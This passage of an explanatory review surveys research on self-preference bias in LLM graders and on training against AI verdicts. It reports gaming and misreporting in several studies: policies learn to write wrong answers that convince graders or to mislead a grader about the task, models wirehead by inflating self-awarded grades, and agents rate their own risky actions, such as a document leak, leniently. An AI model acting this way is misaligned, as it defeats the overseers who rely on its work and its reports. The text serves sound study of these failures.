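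Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points, and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. Shifts that large could change the order of closely matched models. The other ten shifts ranged from −2.1 to +2.6. Gemma 3 4B was the smallest Gemma model, and its verdicts matched the reference on only 71% of criteria. GPT-5's result is more worrying because developers are more likely to use a model of that kind as a grader. The 4.6 points may also be an underestimate, because an OpenAI model had a vote in the reference. When the researchers removed that vote, GPT-5's ratio of wrongly credited criteria rose from 1.5 to 1.7.

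Some graders gave themselves less undeserved credit than they gave unrelated models. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly credited 17% of the criteria its own answers had missed, compared with 24% of those missed by unrelated models. Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5 also had ratios below 1. Scout still raised its own overall score by 2.6 points, which is possible because the ratio covers only undeserved credit, while the score also depends on credit that the grader wrongly withholds.

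Self-preference was also stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria without a theme label. The estimate for communication is so imprecise, though, that the true increase could be anywhere from slight to very large.

### One scale for both results

Roytburg and colleagues' control removes about 90% of the effect, while Pombal and colleagues report a grader that is 20 times more lenient towards itself. These results sound incompatible, but they are easier to compare if we apply the first study's subtraction to the second study's error rates. For GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench, subtracting 1.9 from 38.0 leaves about 36 points, or 95% of its undeserved self-preference, while for Gemma 3 12B the subtraction leaves nothing.

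Averaged over all 12 graders, the remainder is about 32% on LiveCodeBench, 11% on IFEval and −1% on HealthBench. The IFEval figure is almost the same as the 10.4% that Roytburg and colleagues found. The comparison is rough, because Roytburg and colleagues matched wrong answers question by question, while Pombal and colleagues mostly compared overall rates. But the two papers' results are much closer than their headline numbers. The 89.6% is an average over many graders, many of them small, and the 20 comes from the most extreme grader on one task.

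Both sets of results suggest that counting how often a grader backs its own wrong answers greatly exaggerates its self-preference, because most graders are nearly as likely to back other models' wrong answers. But in both sets, some graders still show a substantial excess preference for their own answers after the controls. The strongest cases are capable models such as Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-5, which make few mistakes but often fail to recognize them. Size alone doesn't predict the excess, as the Llama models show. Subtracting the same few points from every grader's score for itself wouldn't work as a correction, because it would penalize graders that already underrate themselves.

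### More recent graders

Later tests with other controls have given mixed results. In the story-selection experiment, Chae and colleagues found no average self-preference after their adjustments. But the ten graders differed considerably, so individual graders may still have been biased.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) looked for family bias in answers from three models, using human ratings to adjust for quality. The remaining effects were all below 0.04 standard deviations and indistinguishable from chance.

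*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a much clearer preference in medicine. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. All eight models favored their own answers, including some whose answers the others ranked among the worst. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the difference was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

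Comparing how different graders rank the same answer controls for its quality. Random guessing can't easily explain the result either. A model that ranked at random would, on average, put its own answer in the middle, which is too high for a weak answer and too low for a strong one. These models ranked their own answers too high whether the answers were weak or strong.

An honest difference of medical opinion could still produce this pattern. A model that considers one drug the best treatment will recommend it when answering and look for it when grading. It would score another model's answer just as highly if that answer recommended the same drug. Ansari and colleagues compared rankings of the same answer. They did not compare a model's rankings of different answers with the same advice, so their main result can't separate a preference for its own text from agreement with its own conclusions.

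## Why would a grader favour text like its own?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations. A grader may recognize its own text and favour it for that reason. It may favour any text that it finds easy to predict, which includes most of what it writes. It may have learned from the same material as the model that wrote the answer. Or it may be lenient because the answer already stands in the conversation as its own work. All four could be true at once, but they predict favour for different answers:

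| Explanation | Answers that should benefit | Answers that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The grader's own, especially if it is good at identifying them | Other models' answers, unless the grader mistakes them for its own |
| Familiarity | Any answer the grader finds easy to predict | The grader's own answers when their wording is unusual |
| Shared training | Answers by models that learned from the grader's text or a relative's | Answers by models with a different training history |
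| Commitment | An answer in the grader's own turn of the conversation | The same answer in a new conversation |

### Recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) ran the best-known test of recognition in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries. They then showed each model an article with two summaries, one of them its own, and asked which it had written. In a separate prompt, they asked which it preferred. They asked every question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the probability that the model gave to its own, so guessing would score 0.5.

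GPT-4 scored 0.67 for recognition and 0.71 for preference on XSUM, and 0.75 and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. The two weaker models scored much closer to 0.5. To test whether recognition causes preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to recognise its own summaries, using 500 articles for training and the other 500 for testing. They also trained control versions on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary.

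| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | Tested on | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | XSUM | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Its own XSUM summaries | XSUM | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Its own CNN/DailyMail summaries | XSUM | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| No extra training | CNN/DailyMail | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| The longer CNN/DailyMail summary | CNN/DailyMail | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The CNN/DailyMail summary with more vowels | CNN/DailyMail | 0.18 | 0.17 |

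A model's preference for its own text rose in step with its ability to recognise that text, even on a collection it had not trained on. Panickssery and colleagues also checked whether the fine-tuned models had simply begun to write better summaries, but graders slightly preferred the summaries from before fine-tuning.

The controls fall on the same line, which the researchers count as evidence of a link between recognition and preference. But the controls also suggest a less interesting explanation, that training a model to answer one question also changes its answer to the other. The two prompts are nearly identical, and both ask for a bare "1" or "2". The model that had learned to pick the longer summary probably kept doing so when the question changed. Training GPT-3.5 to pick its own summary may likewise have taught it to pick that summary whatever the question. If so, the experiment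 does little to explain why an ordinary grader prefers its own text. Panickssery and colleagues say that their results support the causal claim but do not fully validate it.

The recognition explanation also requires graders to be able to recognize their own text, and many newer models do this badly. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written a text, and their answers were close to random. On the simpler question of whether they had written it themselves, most scored below 90%, which is the score a model would get by always answering no if each of the ten had written a tenth of the texts.

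Other tests of self-recognition disagree. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Laine and colleagues found that some models identified their own text clearly more often than chance, while Davidson and colleagues found that models picked the answer they considered best, whoever had written it. The second result suggests that a model can appear to recognise its own text because it prefers that text, the reverse of what Panickssery and colleagues proposed.

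Chat training may matter too. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that Ackerman and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognized its own text on a range of tasks, while the pretrained version did poorly. If recognition caused most self-preference, chat versions should prefer their own text more strongly. Chen, Wang and colleagues found the opposite for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. In one set of comparisons, the pretrained model's win rate for its own answers was 25.6 points above the reference, compared with 0.2 points for the chat version. But much of the 25.6 points may come from a poor grader guessing, so the comparison is only weak evidence against the recognition account.

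A model might still detect its own text without being able to say so. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) looks for such a signal in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. The paper compares this method with a simpler one that judges authorship by how easily the model can predict the text. A grader could also rely on predictability, so it is hard to tell whether it recognises text as its own or only finds it familiar.

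### Familiarity

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a particular model to predict. The model reads the text one token at a time and, at each step, assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.8, 0.25 and 0.625. Their product is 0.125, and its cube root is 0.5. The perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 2, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If the probabilities were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the perplexity would be 10. A model mostly writes tokens to which it gives high probability, so its perplexity on its own text tends to be low.

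In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) proposed that graders favour their own text because they favour low-perplexity text in general. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with a human vote on two models' answers. GPT-4 showed the largest bias of the eight graders. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

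The researchers then sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared each grader's choices with the human votes. They could do this for six open models. Four of them (Koala, a Pythia model and two versions of Vicuna) favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. Their preference was about as strong whether or not one of the answers was their own. If recognition were the cause, a grader's own answers should have had an extra advantage.

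Dolly and StableLM did not follow the pattern. The researchers also couldn't calculate perplexity for GPT-4, so the test leaves out the grader with the most bias. They later found that several Llama models, up to Llama 3.1, also favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. But the Arena data had no votes on those models' own answers, so the researchers couldn't repeat the comparison between a model's own text and other text.

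The familiarity explanation also predicts that a grader will favour text from models in its own family. Related models learn from much of the same text and assign high probability to similar phrasing, so a grader should predict a related model's answer more easily than an unrelated model's. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) tested this with four families of open models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Graders compared answers to 194 prompts in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in all, and no model judged its own text.

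To separate favour from quality, the researchers compared how each model family's answers did with the related grader and with the three unrelated ones. In all four families, the answers did better with the related grader, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A simpler comparison of how one grader treated different families would have made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost neutral, because Qwen wrote better answers, but the corrected figure was 7.6 points for both.

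The graders gave each token of a related model's answer a typical probability of about 0.50 (a perplexity of 2), compared with 0.25 (a perplexity of 4) for an unrelated model's. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this difference in a statistical model of the verdicts, the estimated effect of family fell by 61% but remained statistically significant.

The researchers do not claim that familiarity causes 61% of family bias. Answers from related models may be easy to predict and also share something else that the grader favours. The researchers also measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each answer. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. The researchers counted these cases as ties, which probably hid some of the bias.

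### Shared training

Models can also become related after pretraining, through distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher). *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether teachers favour their students. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two pretrained models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The teachers then judged the students against one another.

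The leakage score measures the percentage by which each teacher's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two teachers' win rates for that student. If two students are equally good, and each teacher gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other student 40%, each student's average is 50% and the score is 20%, because 60 is 20% more than 50.

| Teachers and graders | Mistral students | Qwen students |
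|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both pairs that include Gemini show strong leakage, while the GPT-4o and Llama pair shows almost none. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama have similar writing styles and preferences, so neither gives its own student much advantage. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, but it shows that leakage is not inevitable when a teacher grades its own student.

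Using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues varied the relation between the grader and the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relation of the writer to the grader | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| A student of the grader | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative, such as GPT-4o when GPT-4 Turbo grades | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative, such as GPT-4o when GPT-3.5 Turbo grades | 2.8% |

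The second row covers two generations of distillation, in which a student wrote the answers used to train a new student. The original teacher favoured the new student almost as much as it had favoured its direct student, even when the new answers were to different prompts.

The graders did not seem to recognise their own students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify these answers, they were right between 30% and 53% of the time, no better than guessing overall. Yet BERT, a much older and smaller language model, learned to tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. The answers therefore carried clear marks of the teacher, and graders could favour those marks without identifying where they came from. Style was one such mark, since removing distinctive style from the answers reduced the score for one pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

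This matters when developers distil from one another. A developer may choose another company's model as its grader to avoid self-preference, but if it trained its own model on text from that company's models, the grader is a teacher judging its student. Two companies that distil from the same third model also end up with related models, even if the models' names don't show it. Pombal and colleagues suspect that distillation has left most models related to some degree, but most developers don't disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to check.

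Leakage rose with the share of a teacher's text in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. It was much lower, at 5.2%, when the teachers chose between pairs of existing answers and the students learned from those choices through DPO. In this experiment, students picked up less of what a teacher favours from its choices than from its writing.

Shared training should also make two models less biased against each other, because their answers become more alike. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 200,000 conversations. Llama's excess win rate for its own answers fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points, and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. Some of the change may come from better grading, since both models started out untrained for the task.

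Models from 2025 favour their own families much less consistently. In Pombal and colleagues' HealthBench results, Gemma 3 4B raised the scores of its two larger siblings by 8.5 and 5.8 points out of 100. But GPT-5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B each marked the other down by 1.5 to 2 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 raised each other's scores by only about half a point. Gemma 3 27B raised its small sibling's score by 4.4 points, but Qwen3 30B raised the same model's score by 4.9, so Gemma's increase is not clear evidence of family bias. Each family had a vote in the reference, which may have hidden some favouritism.

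### Commitment

All these experiments gave the grader an answer in a new prompt. A model can also grade an answer in the conversation where it wrote it, as when a coding agent finishes a change and the user asks whether it is safe to accept. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that grading in the same conversation makes models more lenient.

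The experiment has the model rate the same action in three positions. In the baseline, a user presents the action in a new conversation and asks for a rating. In the "previous turn" version, the action appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the "same turn" version, the model produces the action and the rating in a single message.

In one test, GPT-5 rated its own fixes for real software problems, and the projects' tests determined which fixes worked. The AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version. The ratings of faulty fixes rose more than those of working ones.

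Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had leaked the document itself earlier. In another test, the researchers planted codebase comments that led models to write insecure code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such code when the code appeared as its own work. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not consistently help.

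Style can't explain the change, because the text is identical in both places. A statement of authorship doesn't explain it either, because telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Position alone was often not enough. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even with the fixes placed in Claude's own turn. In the coding tests, the large effect appeared only when the model's own text was in its own turn. In a set of invented computer-use scenarios, however, models were more lenient towards actions placed in their own turn even when they had not generated them.

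Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to people's tendency to defend a choice they have already made. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers a possible mechanism. Its experiments suggest that a model can tell its own output from inserted text by checking whether the text in its turn fits its internal activations from before the text appeared. That would explain why another model's code in the same place has less effect, but nobody has shown that this check causes the leniency.

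Commitment probably has little to do with most self-preference in training, because the software normally sends an answer to the grader in a new prompt. It matters more for agents that review their own work as they go.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

Pombal and colleagues tested recognition and familiarity on the same nine open-weight graders, all current in 2025. They measured self-preference with the ratio of wrongly given credit from their main experiments, where 1 means no self-preference. To test recognition, they split each grader's own answers by whether the grader identified them as its own. To test familiarity, they sorted answers by perplexity, divided them into quarters, and recalculated the ratio within each quarter.

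| Task | Own answers it recognized | Own answers it did not recognize | Lowest-perplexity quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programs) | 1.88 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 1.16 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 1.01 | 0.78 | 1.03 |

If familiarity were the whole explanation, the ratio should be close to 1 among answers that are all easy to predict. For programs it was 1.48, so the graders favoured their own programs over others in the same low-perplexity group. On the other two tasks it was close to 1, but these graders showed little self-preference on those tasks overall, with an average ratio of 0.99 on HealthBench. The higher-perplexity quarters contained too few of the graders' own failures to give reliable figures.

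In the programming experiment, graders showed self-preference only for programs they recognized as their own. But the researchers split only the graders' own programs by recognition. A faulty program that looks sound may lead a grader both to claim it and to pass it, much as Davidson and colleagues' models claimed the best answer as their own. A fairer test would also include programs by other models that the grader wrongly claimed. If the grader passed those just as readily, apparent quality would explain the result better than authorship.

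Pombal and colleagues also found more self-preference when graders compared two answers than when they scored a single answer or marked it against criteria. They suggest that a direct comparison makes it easier for a grader to identify its own answer. A direct comparison would also make a difference in familiarity more obvious, so this result fits both explanations.

Two studies of 2026 models challenge different explanations. Ansari and colleagues told eight medical graders which model had written each answer. If recognition drove self-preference, this should have increased the bias, especially in models that recognize their own text poorly, but the bias fell by about 8%. Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity, because it cannot explain why an "own" label raises the score of identical text. They add that a grader's own selection of story sentences should have been the most familiar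 to it, yet the average preference disappeared after adjustments. This second argument is weaker, because none of the graders had written the sentences, and their selections may have differed little in perplexity.

Familiarity better explains why graders favour related models and students whose text they cannot identify. It doesn't fully explain the results for programs, where recognition or the appearance of quality also seems to contribute. Labels and placement in a model's own turn have separate effects, which depend on how the prompt presents the answer. The evidence is most limited for the strongest graders, because the nine-model comparison leaves out GPT-5, which had by far the highest ratio on programs.

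A grader may also favour its own text because it applies the same standard when it grades as when it writes. One of Wataoka and colleagues' examples suggests this. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. People preferred the direct list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. A grader applying its own standard would favour any answer that met it, even if the wording was unfamiliar. In line with this, Chen, Wang and colleagues found that rewriting both answers in a common style reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

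## What happens when a model is trained on an AI grader's verdicts?

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) says that optimizing a model against a grader steers the model toward the grader's errors instead of averaging them out. In several experiments, policies trained on AI verdicts learned to exploit such errors. It is much less certain that training also strengthens a grader's preference for its own text.

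### When a preference affects the update

Suppose a model grades its own answers and adds the same bonus to every grade because it wrote the answers. GRPO subtracts the group's mean grade from each grade, so the bonus cancels out and doesn't change the update, provided no grade reaches the top of the scale.

A bonus that varies with an answer's text doesn't cancel out. Answers from the same policy differ in wording and layout, so some resemble the grader's usual text more than others. Suppose likeness runs from 0 to 1, and the grader adds 0.4 × likeness to each answer's true quality:

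| Answer | Quality | Likeness | Grade | Advantage without the bonus | Advantage with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | +1.34 | −0.65 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.68 | +0.45 | −1.09 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.74 | −0.45 | +0.22 |
| D | 0.4 | 1 | 0.80 | −1.34 | +1.53 |

The worst answer now has the highest grade, and the update makes the two worse answers more likely and the two better ones less likely. If training continued until the policy wrote only answers like D, its average quality would fall from 0.55 to 0.40, but a developer who looked only at the grades would see their average rise steadily from 0.73 to 0.80.

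The example is a bad case because the answers most like the grader's text are also the worst. If the better answers were more like the grader's text, the same bonus would do little harm. The size of the bonus also matters, since answer A would keep the top grade if the weight were below 0.3 instead of 0.4.

The bonus also has a limit if the grader stays fixed. Once all the policy's answers resemble the grader's text equally, they all get the same bonus and it cancels out, although the policy may have lost quality by then. The preference can keep growing only if the grader changes along with the policy.

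Even a constant bonus matters when training compares answers from different sources. Suppose a DPO pair contains the grader's own answer, with a quality of 0.5, and another model's answer, with a quality of 0.6. A bonus of 0.2 raises the score of the grader's answer to 0.7, and training then reinforces the worse answer.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) showed that differences in reward within a group of outputs are enough to pass a grader's preferences to the model being trained, even preferences unrelated to the task. Small Llama and Qwen models wrote lists of invented words or numbers in groups of eight. The grader was a copy of the same model with a preference for one animal, such as elephants, and it scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list. The model being trained never saw any text written by the grader, and lists that named the animals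 got the lowest reward in their group.

After 80 updates, the policy's preference had shifted towards the grader's animal in 17 of 46 valid tests, compared with a paired run whose grader preferred a different animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animals' names by several percent. In two of the tests, Kim and Choi then trained the policy on the average of the two graders' scores, which removed only the difference between the graders. The policy changed as much as before, but its preference no longer shifted.

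### Learning to convince the grader

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts on whether its answers were correct. The model answered grade-school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its usual reasoning. In each round, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded them without seeing the solutions. Zhou then used DPO to train the model on pairs of answers, one it had passed and one it had failed. A program also checked the final answers, but Zhou did not use its results in training.

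The table shows the results on 1,319 test questions before and after two rounds. The first two rows are averages over three training runs, and the last row comes from one of them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the grader passed | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the grader passed | 65% | 91% |

Before training, the grader's pass rate already exceeded the true accuracy by 51 points, and training widened that gap to 74. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the grader passed. Accuracy rose by about three points and the gap hardly changed, so using the grader's verdicts as the reward caused the widening.

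Allowing the policy to reason made the gap far smaller. A simple formula explains much of the difference:

gap = share of answers that are wrong × share of those that pass − share that are right × share of those that fail

The gap therefore cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. On one set of problems, Qwen3-4B answered 84% correctly with reasoning, which limited the gap to 16 points. Zhou measured a gap of only about 9 points, but the grader still passed 54% of the wrong answers after training. Reasoning helped mainly by reducing the number of wrong answers the grader could pass. The problem is therefore most serious on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong.

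Self-preference might seem an obvious explanation, because the model was grading itself. To test whether the wrong answers would convince other graders, Zhou gave the same answers to larger Qwen models and to models from other families:

| Grader | Wrong answers passed before training | Wrong answers passed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
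| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must agree | 44% | 55% |

Every grader passed more wrong answers after training, although the policy had trained only on Qwen3-4B's verdicts. The policy had learned to write errors that look right to graders in general. The share of wrong answers passed rose most for the Qwen graders, which could indicate a smaller effect of model family, but Gemma's share started so high that it had little room to rise.

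The three-family panel was barely stricter than Llama alone, because its members tended to pass the same wrong answers. All three passed 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent. With the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41% to 73% on a smaller set of questions.

Training on a grader's verdicts doesn't always have this effect. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and grader, its pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs without any gain in accuracy. The other two runs showed no inflation.

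### Making the grader answer first

Zhou told the grader to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject an answer when unsure, but it still passed 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the grader to write down its own final answer before comparing, and to pass the policy's answer only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers it passed fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was still in the prompt.

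Zhou's explanation is anchoring, in which seeing the policy's answer influences the grader's own solution. A grader that works independently can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when it could not see the policy's answer, so an independent check should pass at most 7% of wrong answers. When told only to solve the problem first, the grader passed 71.9%, about ten times that limit, which suggests that it did not work independently.

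The order of the steps may not be the only difference. With its reasoning suppressed, the same model had answered about 30% of this smaller set of questions correctly, but when it committed to an answer first, it was right 97% of the time. It probably had more room to work out the problem in the second case. Zhou reports that in the experiment with Gemma, the independent solver could reason and write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary grader could write only 256.

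The independent check also worked as a reward. Zhou repeated the Qwen3-4B training with a grader that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. The grader passed none of about 380 wrong answers during the runs. This prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

This method requires a final answer that a program can match and a grader that can solve the task. In a programming test, Zhou had graders choose the best of 16 programs for each problem, then compared the pass rate the graders gave the chosen programs with those programs' true pass rate. Committing first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter grader, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter grader, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

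### Satisfying the rubric without improving the answer

Many medical questions have no single final answer to match, so developers use rubrics instead. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether rubrics prevent exploitation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers for reference, but their marks did not affect training.

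Every 25 updates, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader had newly credited. They then calculated what share of these credits, by weight, all three reference models rejected:

| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

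By the end of the medical run, nearly two thirds of GPT-4o-mini's new credits were wrong by this standard. These figures are conservative, because a credit counted as correct if even one reference model agreed with the grader.

The share of new credits that are mistakes can rise even if the number of errors doesn't, because the policy runs out of genuine improvements to make. But the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as its grader did eventually get worse. Its HealthBench score peaked after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of its run.

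Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly awarded credit into three kinds. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as giving a treatment without its dose when the rubric requires both. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered a related point or the general topic instead of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly identical for both graders.

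Self-preference is an unlikely cause, because the policy came from Alibaba and both graders came from OpenAI. Larger policies had the same problem. For policies with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the share of new credits that were wrong rose by about 25 points on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

Even accurate marking didn't guarantee better answers. The researchers asked the three reference models to compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original, untrained model. With the rubric in front of them, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had changed their ratings as follows:

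| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics probably contributed to this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to correctness or things to leave out, so adding material reliably earned points. The trained policy's answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The researchers didn't test whether rubrics with more penalties would have prevented this. They also used AI graders to compare the trained and untrained models' answers, and doctors might have been more tolerant of the longer ones.

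Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require another grader. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. If training teaches the policy what the rubric requires, this difference should shrink. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the difference stopped shrinking around when the reference score peaked, while GPT-4o-mini's own grades kept rising. They trained only once in each setup, so it is unclear how reliably the signal would work elsewhere.

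### Fooling graders that reason

If a weak grader is easy to exploit, one remedy is to let it reason before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta and Yale in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as a reference grader, treated its scores (from 0 to 9) as correct, and fine-tuned Qwen3 models to reproduce them. Some models learned to give only a score, and others also learned to imitate the reference grader's written reasoning.

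Three small policies were trained with GRPO on these graders' scores. Most policies trained with the score-only graders eventually earned the maximum score from their own grader, while their scores from the reference grader fell. Larger graders delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Policies trained with the reasoning graders scored well with both their own grader and the reference grader, and their reference scores rose especially fast after 700 to 1,000 updates.

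The researchers then inspected 100 examples of output from one of the successful policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B. It consistently avoided the task and added text that misled the grader about what the user had asked and how good the answer was. The reference grader rewarded this even after several revisions of its instructions meant to prevent it.

The same policy also did well on the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a standard set. It scored 89.6%, above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning grader that compared answers in pairs, used similar methods and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3.

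A grader's agreement with a trusted reference grader, the usual test of its quality, didn't predict how well policies trained on its verdicts would score with the reference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the score-only grader with 14 billion parameters reached 87.8, and the reasoning grader with 4 billion reached 85.9. Adding rubrics raised the larger grader's agreement to 89.7, but policies still learned to exploit it. The agreement test used answers from ordinary models, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of answers and repeats those that earn high grades.

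When the graders learned to reason without imitating the reference grader, policies again did well only with the grader that had trained them, so reasoning alone didn't make the difference either. Imitation may have passed on the reference grader's weaknesses along with its standards, much as students inherit their teachers' preferences. That would explain why a trick that worked on the small grader also worked on the large one. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so it is unclear how well the trick would work on other companies' graders. The other two policies, based on Qwen models, did worse on the benchmark.

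### When the grade is part of the answer

In all these experiments, the policy could raise its reward only by writing something that a grader approved. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) instead had models grade their own answers and used those grades as the reward. Wireheading means taking control of the measurement of success instead of succeeding at the task. This setup encourages it because a self-awarded grade of 1 always earns the full reward, while an honest grade for an imperfect answer earns less.

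Africa and Ting trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B for 500 rounds on arithmetic, film-review classification and news summaries. They compared three setups:

| Setup | What the model wrote | What determined the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An answer | An external check |
| Honest | An answer and a grade | An external check |
| Self-grade | An answer and a grade | The model's own grade |

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its grades rose to about 0.95. The measured quality of those summaries was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control setup. Across the experiment, self-assigned grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 on summaries but by about 0.20 on film reviews, where answers are clearly right or wrong.

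Models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when the grade had no effect on the reward, so rewarding the self-grade accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation. The external check probably contributed to the 0.55, because it measured how much wording a summary shared with a human-written one, and even a good summary may share little. Rewarding the self-grade didn't always stop the model from doing the task, since Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

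The experiment shows the danger of training a model to write its own reward, but it isn't evidence of self-preference, because the models graded only their own answers and the update directly reinforced the high number. When a separate call to a grader supplies the reward, a policy can't raise its grade just by writing a higher number.

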